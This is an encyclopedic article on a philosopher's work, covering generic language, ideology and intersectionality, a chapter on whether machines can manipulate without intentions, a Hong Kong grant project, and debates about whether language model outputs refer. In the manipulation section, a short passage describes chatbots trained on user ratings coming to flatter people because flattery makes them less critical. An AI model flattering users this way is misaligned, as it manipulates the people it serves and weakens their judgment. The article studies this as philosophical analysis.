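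McKeever's later work is more concerned with the harm that language can do. Generic statements such as "Tigers have stripes" and "Ducks lay eggs" are true, although a few tigers have no stripes and no male duck lays eggs. Because generics don't specify how many members of a group they cover, counterexamples rarely refute them. This can do damage when the generic is about people. Someone who says "Girls are bad at maths" can dismiss any number of girls who are good at it as exceptions, and a child who hears the statement may conclude that girls are bad at maths by nature.

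*Social and Political Aspects of Generic Language and Speech* (2021), by McKeever and Rachel Sterken, is a chapter in a Routledge handbook that Sterken co-edited. Sarah-Jane Leslie had already examined how people can use the peculiar meaning of generics to oppress others, and Sally Haslanger had argued that generics help to instil ideologies.

### Ideology and intersectionality

In *Ideology and Intersectionality*, a chapter in a 2024 Oxford handbook, McKeever says that Haslanger's explanation requires a workable theory of ideology and that nobody has one. In the manuscript he lists his affiliation as the AI & Humanity Lab at the University of Hong Kong and gives a university email address, which is better evidence that he held a position there than anything on the lab's web pages.

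He starts with two objections he regards as provisional. Philosophers apply the word "ideology" to things as different as National Socialism, analytic political philosophy and the belief that crop-tops are cute, and Marx never defined it precisely. His main argument concerns what the leading theories share. For Tommie Shelby, an ideology is a set of widely shared, distorted beliefs that people hold for motives they don't recognise. Haslanger replies that people can live by an ideology without believing it, so she includes concepts, norms and social scripts. Both think ideology creates or sustains oppression.

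But oppression is *intersectional*, a term from the legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw. In one court case she discussed in 1989, Black women complained that General Motors discriminated against them as Black women. The court would consider race discrimination or sex discrimination, but not a separate category for Black women. Crenshaw argued that Black women suffer more than the sum of racism and sexism. McKeever infers that this is a problem for theories of ideology, because racist ideology plus sexist ideology seems to yield only racist oppression plus sexist oppression.

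This doesn't follow, because separate causes can have a joint effect greater than the sum of their individual effects. Suppose a firm hires only men for its factory and only white people for its office. A Black man can still work in the factory and a white woman in the office, but the two simple prejudices together exclude Black women from both. Theorists can also recognise ideologies specifically about Black women, and one of Shelby's own examples is the belief that Black women on welfare are lazy and promiscuous.

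McKeever also uses the Laffer curve, the idea that cutting tax rates can increase revenue. In his partly fictional history, politicians in the 1980s used it to justify tax cuts that hurt the poor, and so disproportionately hurt Black people. The curve meets the conditions for being an ideology and harms Black people, but it doesn't seem to be a *racist* ideology, and he argues that existing theories can't explain why not. Shelby could answer that a racist ideology has to include beliefs about race. McKeever expects some readers to call the Laffer curve racist, and replies that "ideology" would then cover too much to be useful.

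He tentatively proposes holism, the view that philosophers can only assess all of a society's ideologies together. A serious drawback is that racism and National Socialism would no longer count as ideologies in their own right. Holism may also be unnecessary. In *Intersection Is Not Identity, or How to Distinguish Overlapping Systems of Injustice*, Dembroff uses the example of a statue and its clay to resist a similar step from "inseparable" to "indistinguishable". Dembroff isn't replying to McKeever, but if patriarchy and white supremacy can overlap and remain two systems, sexist and racist ideology probably can too.

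### Ordinary language philosophy

Cappelen and McKeever also published *In defense of ordinary language philosophy* in *Metaphilosophy* in 2022, and PhilArchive lists three citations of it. Ordinary language philosophers, such as J. L. Austin and Gilbert Ryle in mid-twentieth-century Oxford, thought that close attention to how people use words could solve or dissolve many philosophical problems. This approach is compatible with Cappelen's work in conceptual engineering, since anyone who wants to improve a word has good reason to find out first what it already does. Austin himself treated ordinary language as a starting point rather than the final authority.

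## Work on machines and language models

As of November 2025, PhilArchive's list of McKeever's publications included only one work on AI, a chapter he wrote with Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken and Eliot Michaelson. It was published in 2022 in *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation*, a Routledge collection. *Manipulative Machines* asks how to think about manipulation if machines can do it, and seeks an answer that covers everything from Facebook's advertising algorithm to a superintelligent AI.

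### Manipulation without intentions

Sterken, Pepp and Michaelson later restated the argument for a general audience in a Cardiff University blog post, *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024). The AI & Humanity Lab credits the post to those three and not to McKeever, so it is good evidence of what the chapter argues, but its examples may not be ones he would choose.

According to the post, most philosophers who work on manipulation think a manipulator must intend, consciously or not, to get someone to do something, and must show too little concern for that person as an agent. For example, a salesman who invents a rival buyer to rush a customer does both.

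The usual theory of manipulation requires an intention, which causes trouble when the manipulator is a machine. Suppose an engineer at Instagram builds a program to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. It measures interest by how long people watch and how often they click. After some training, it shows Americans of every political persuasion far-right videos urging insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others find them repulsive but can't look away. Something seems to have manipulated at least the second group, especially anyone who goes on to buy a gun. Yet on the usual theory nobody and nothing manipulated these people, because the engineer didn't expect this result and the program doesn't seem to have intentions.

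The example depends on the engineer's ignorance. If the company looks at the viewing figures and leaves the program running, it is much easier to say the company is manipulating people. So the usual theory mainly has trouble with effects nobody has noticed. There could be a lot of these, since a program that chooses different videos for each of a billion users does many things no employee sees.

The chapter considers three views, including a "conservative" one and a "dismissive" one. On the dismissive view, it doesn't matter much whether machines literally manipulate anyone, as long as people can classify them as manipulative. US customs law counts tomatoes as vegetables, whatever botanists think, and a regulator could similarly count the Instagram program as manipulative. This view has some appeal, because a company's duty not to push guns on frightened people hardly depends on the definition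 of a word. But a regulator still needs a principle for distinguishing the Instagram program from a weather app that gets people to carry umbrellas, and any good one will look a lot like a theory of manipulation.

The conservative view slightly modifies theories that define manipulation by the kind of influence involved. The post begins with a simple version, on which manipulating people means influencing their beliefs, emotions or desires in a way that bypasses their rational decision-making. The Instagram program does this, but so do many innocent things. For example, Daniel, who is three months sober, suddenly wants to get drunk when he is out at dinner and sees a stranger who looks like the ex-partner he used to drink with. The stranger's face has bypassed Daniel's reasoning, but the stranger hasn't manipulated him.

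To solve this, the chapter adds a condition about why the feature or behaviour exists. It counts as manipulation only if it exists partly because it tends to influence people in this way. The stranger's face does not look as it does because of its effect on Daniel. The program, in contrast, shows the videos partly because they get people to watch more than they would rationally have chosen to, and training reinforced whatever kept people watching. Sterken, Pepp and Michaelson write that the chapter develops this intention-free view and that they are optimistic about it. This is presumably the view that the chapter calls conservative, since it makes only a small change to a theory based on influence.

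The new condition deals with Daniel, but other cases are harder. A baby's big eyes and round cheeks make adults feel protective before they think about it, and this may be part of why babies evolved to look that way. A baby's face then seems to meet both conditions, yet few people would call it manipulative. The post says only that manipulation *requires* the two conditions, not that they are enough, so this isn't strictly a counterexample. But if they aren't enough, the post can't use them to conclude, as it does, that the Instagram program manipulates people.

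The best repair is probably to require that the influence gets people to do something they would not have chosen on reflection. The post already describes the videos in this way, and most parents would choose to look after their baby anyway. The same video could then manipulate one viewer and not another, which seems right, since some of the viewers in the example wanted to watch.

It is also not obvious that training favours the videos *because* they bypass reason. The program's score depends on watching time, which a gripping documentary also raises. The philosopher Elliott Sober makes a similar point about evolution with a toy that sorts balls by size. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, but they get there because they are small. A defender can answer that these particular videos keep people watching by bypassing reason, whereas being green does nothing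 to get a ball through a hole. On this view, the bad influence helps explain why training favours the videos, even though the score doesn't measure it.

The post also concludes that companies should take appropriate care before releasing such programs, though it identifies the algorithm itself as the manipulator. This advice is sensible, but it depends little on the claim about who the manipulator is, since companies should take such care either way.

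The theory extends to chatbots, which the post mentions alongside social media. Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers. If flattering answers get high ratings because flattery makes people less critical, training will reinforce flattery for that reason, even though nobody at the company wanted it. On the intention-free view, this could be manipulation even if the chatbot has no intentions. The view matters less for a superintelligent AI with plans of its own, since such an AI could already count as a manipulator on the usual theory.

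### The Hong Kong project

By 2023 McKeever was involved in a project about language models themselves, called "Can AIs and humans understand each other?" The AI & Humanity Lab announced that he and Cappelen had funding for it from Hong Kong's University Grants Committee for 2023/4. The project aims to use results from the philosophy of language and mind to create better models of AI understanding (probably philosophical accounts rather than computer programs). It also aims to respond to prominent arguments that systems like ChatGPT can never achieve human-level understanding.

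HKU's own record of the grant, *Can AIs and humans understand each other?*, names only Cappelen, as principal investigator. It lists a start date of 1 January 2024 and a duration of 36 months, so the project should end at the close of 2026. The grant is for 488,000, presumably in Hong Kong dollars (about US$62,500). That is roughly HK$13,600 a month, probably too little to employ a researcher with a doctorate for the full three years. McKeever may have helped write the application or worked on the project for part of the time, and the two records are consistent with either.

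The AI & Humanity Lab's website attributes several news items, including this announcement and *Cappelen on TV about AI and society*, to a user called "mipmckeever". McKeever therefore probably posted the announcement, and its description of the grant as joint may be his own. That is little reason to doubt the description, since he would know what he had worked on and Cappelen directs the lab.

The items on AI & Humanity Lab's *Cappelen on LLMs in education* go back to about spring 2022 and include a notice for a talk on 6 May 2022 and a call for papers for a special issue on the philosophy of AI in *Inquiry*, the journal McKeever helped to run. The latest items under the username seem to date from early 2024. The username and the Hong Kong affiliation on his ideology manuscript make it fairly likely that he worked for the lab during at least some of that period. The starting date is less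 certain, because a website can attribute old posts to whoever moved them to a new system. None of these pages gives his job title.

His absence from the AI & Humanity Lab's staff page is weak evidence about 2022 or 2023, because the page seems to date from March 2025 or later. An older version doesn't list him either. It is undated but probably comes from around the end of 2024, because it includes two visiting academics whose stays the lab now dates to between December 2024 and March 2025. Both versions seem to be later than the last news item. McKeever may have left by then, or the lab may never have listed him among its researchers.

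It is also hard to find anything the project produced. HKU's record lists no publications. The *Philosophy of AI* page on Cappelen's website lists work with Josh Dever, John Hawthorne and Simon Goldstein. Cappelen and Dever also have a forthcoming book defending AI cognition. Its subject fits the project's second aim very well, but neither the lab nor the university connects it to the grant.

McKeever's three co-authors on manipulation spoke about human-AI communication at a workshop in Oslo in June 2022, but the programme did not list him as a co-author. He was also not among the speakers the lab announced for its workshops on AI agency in November 2023 and on benchmarks in March 2024. Searches found no Substack, essays, talks or papers by McKeever on language models, so his view of whether a model's words refer and his reasons for taking up the subject remain unknown.

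### Whether a model's words refer

Cappelen had already taken a position on the project's question in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), where he and Dever argue that an AI system's outputs can have meaning and use externalism to explain how. Their main example is an imaginary program that scores loan applicants. When the program classes an applicant called Lucie as high risk, the bank takes the output to be about Lucie and about risk. Cappelen and Dever ask what could make this true.

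An externalist looks for the answer partly outside the program, in its history and its relations to people and things. But existing externalist theories were designed for humans. Cappelen and Dever propose removing whatever is peculiar to humans from these theories and applying what remains to machines.

Names are an example of how this might work for a language model. When a chatbot produces the sentence "Kant was born in Königsberg", its use of "Kant" derives from many texts written by people in Kripke's chain of speakers, which leads back to Kant. If this kind of causal link is enough for reference, the chatbot's "Kant" refers to Kant too, regardless of what happens inside the model.

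Kripke also required each new speaker to *intend* to use the name for the same thing as the person they learned it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark has learned the word through the chain of speakers but isn't using it for the emperor. An externalist about language models has to say either that the models have such intentions or that something else can preserve the name's reference.

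*The Outputs of LLMs Are Meaningless* argues against both options. It claims that words need the right kind of intentions behind them to have meaning, and that language models don't have any. Ambiguity makes the first premise attractive. When someone says "I'm going to the bank", their intention seems to settle whether they mean a riverbank or a building. Names are ambiguous in the same way, since many people are called Joan.

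One externalist reply is that deference can replace intentions, so a model's words might get their meaning from human speakers, as the garden-centre customer's "elm" does from people who know their trees. The paper rejects this reply, along with the internalist suggestion that meaning comes purely from how a system's concepts relate to each other. One worry about deference is that it seems to involve intentions too. The customer is trying to use "elm" as other people do, and it is unclear what it would mean for a model to try to do this.

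But it also seems odd to deny that the names models produce ever refer. Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their sister Joan has passed her driving test and asks for a card, and the chatbot writes "Well done, Joan!" There are millions of Joans, but this card is clearly about the user's sister. The name comes from the user's message, so the context settles the ambiguity without relying on the model's intentions. A sceptic can reply that the card is about Joan only because the user takes it that way and sends it to her.

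The sceptical view also has to account for errors. When a chatbot outputs "Kant was born in Berlin", people naturally say that it got something wrong. But if the output is meaningless, the only false thing is what a reader takes it to mean. The sceptical paper offers an explanation of why outputs seem meaningful and how people can learn from them. People can also learn a tree's age from its rings, which aren't in any language. Still, tree rings don't look like sentences, and the sceptic has to say that the millions of people who ask chatbots questions are mistaken in taking the answers to be meaningful.

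There are positions in between. In *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, Green distinguishes what words mean in a language from what a speaker means by them, and considers the appeal to Kripke's chains needlessly controversial. Given such a distinction, a sentence could have its ordinary English meaning even if nobody meant anything by it. This seems plausible for "Water is wet", though it doesn't determine which Joan a card is about. In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler denies that a model's names belong to human chains of communication, but argues that the model's outputs can still have meaning and be true or false. The paper's subtitle mentions "design intention", which suggests that the meaning derives from what the designers wanted the system to do.

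Designers' intentions look more useful for explaining meaning than they did for explaining manipulation. Instagram's engineer did not intend to frighten anyone into buying a gun. A chatbot's designers did not intend it to produce any particular sentence about Kant either, but they did intend it to produce English. The people who made a pocket calculator never thought about most of the sums it would do, yet the figures on its display stand for numbers. A general intention might therefore be enough for meaning, even though it isn't enough for manipulation.

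McKeever's chapter on manipulation doesn't show what he thinks about reference, because someone could hold that a program can manipulate people through how it influences them, without intending to, and also that its words mean nothing without intentions. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) trace disputes about these systems to deep disagreements about the nature of language and cognition. If they are right, better chatbots alone are unlikely to settle whether a chatbot's "Kant" refers to Kant.
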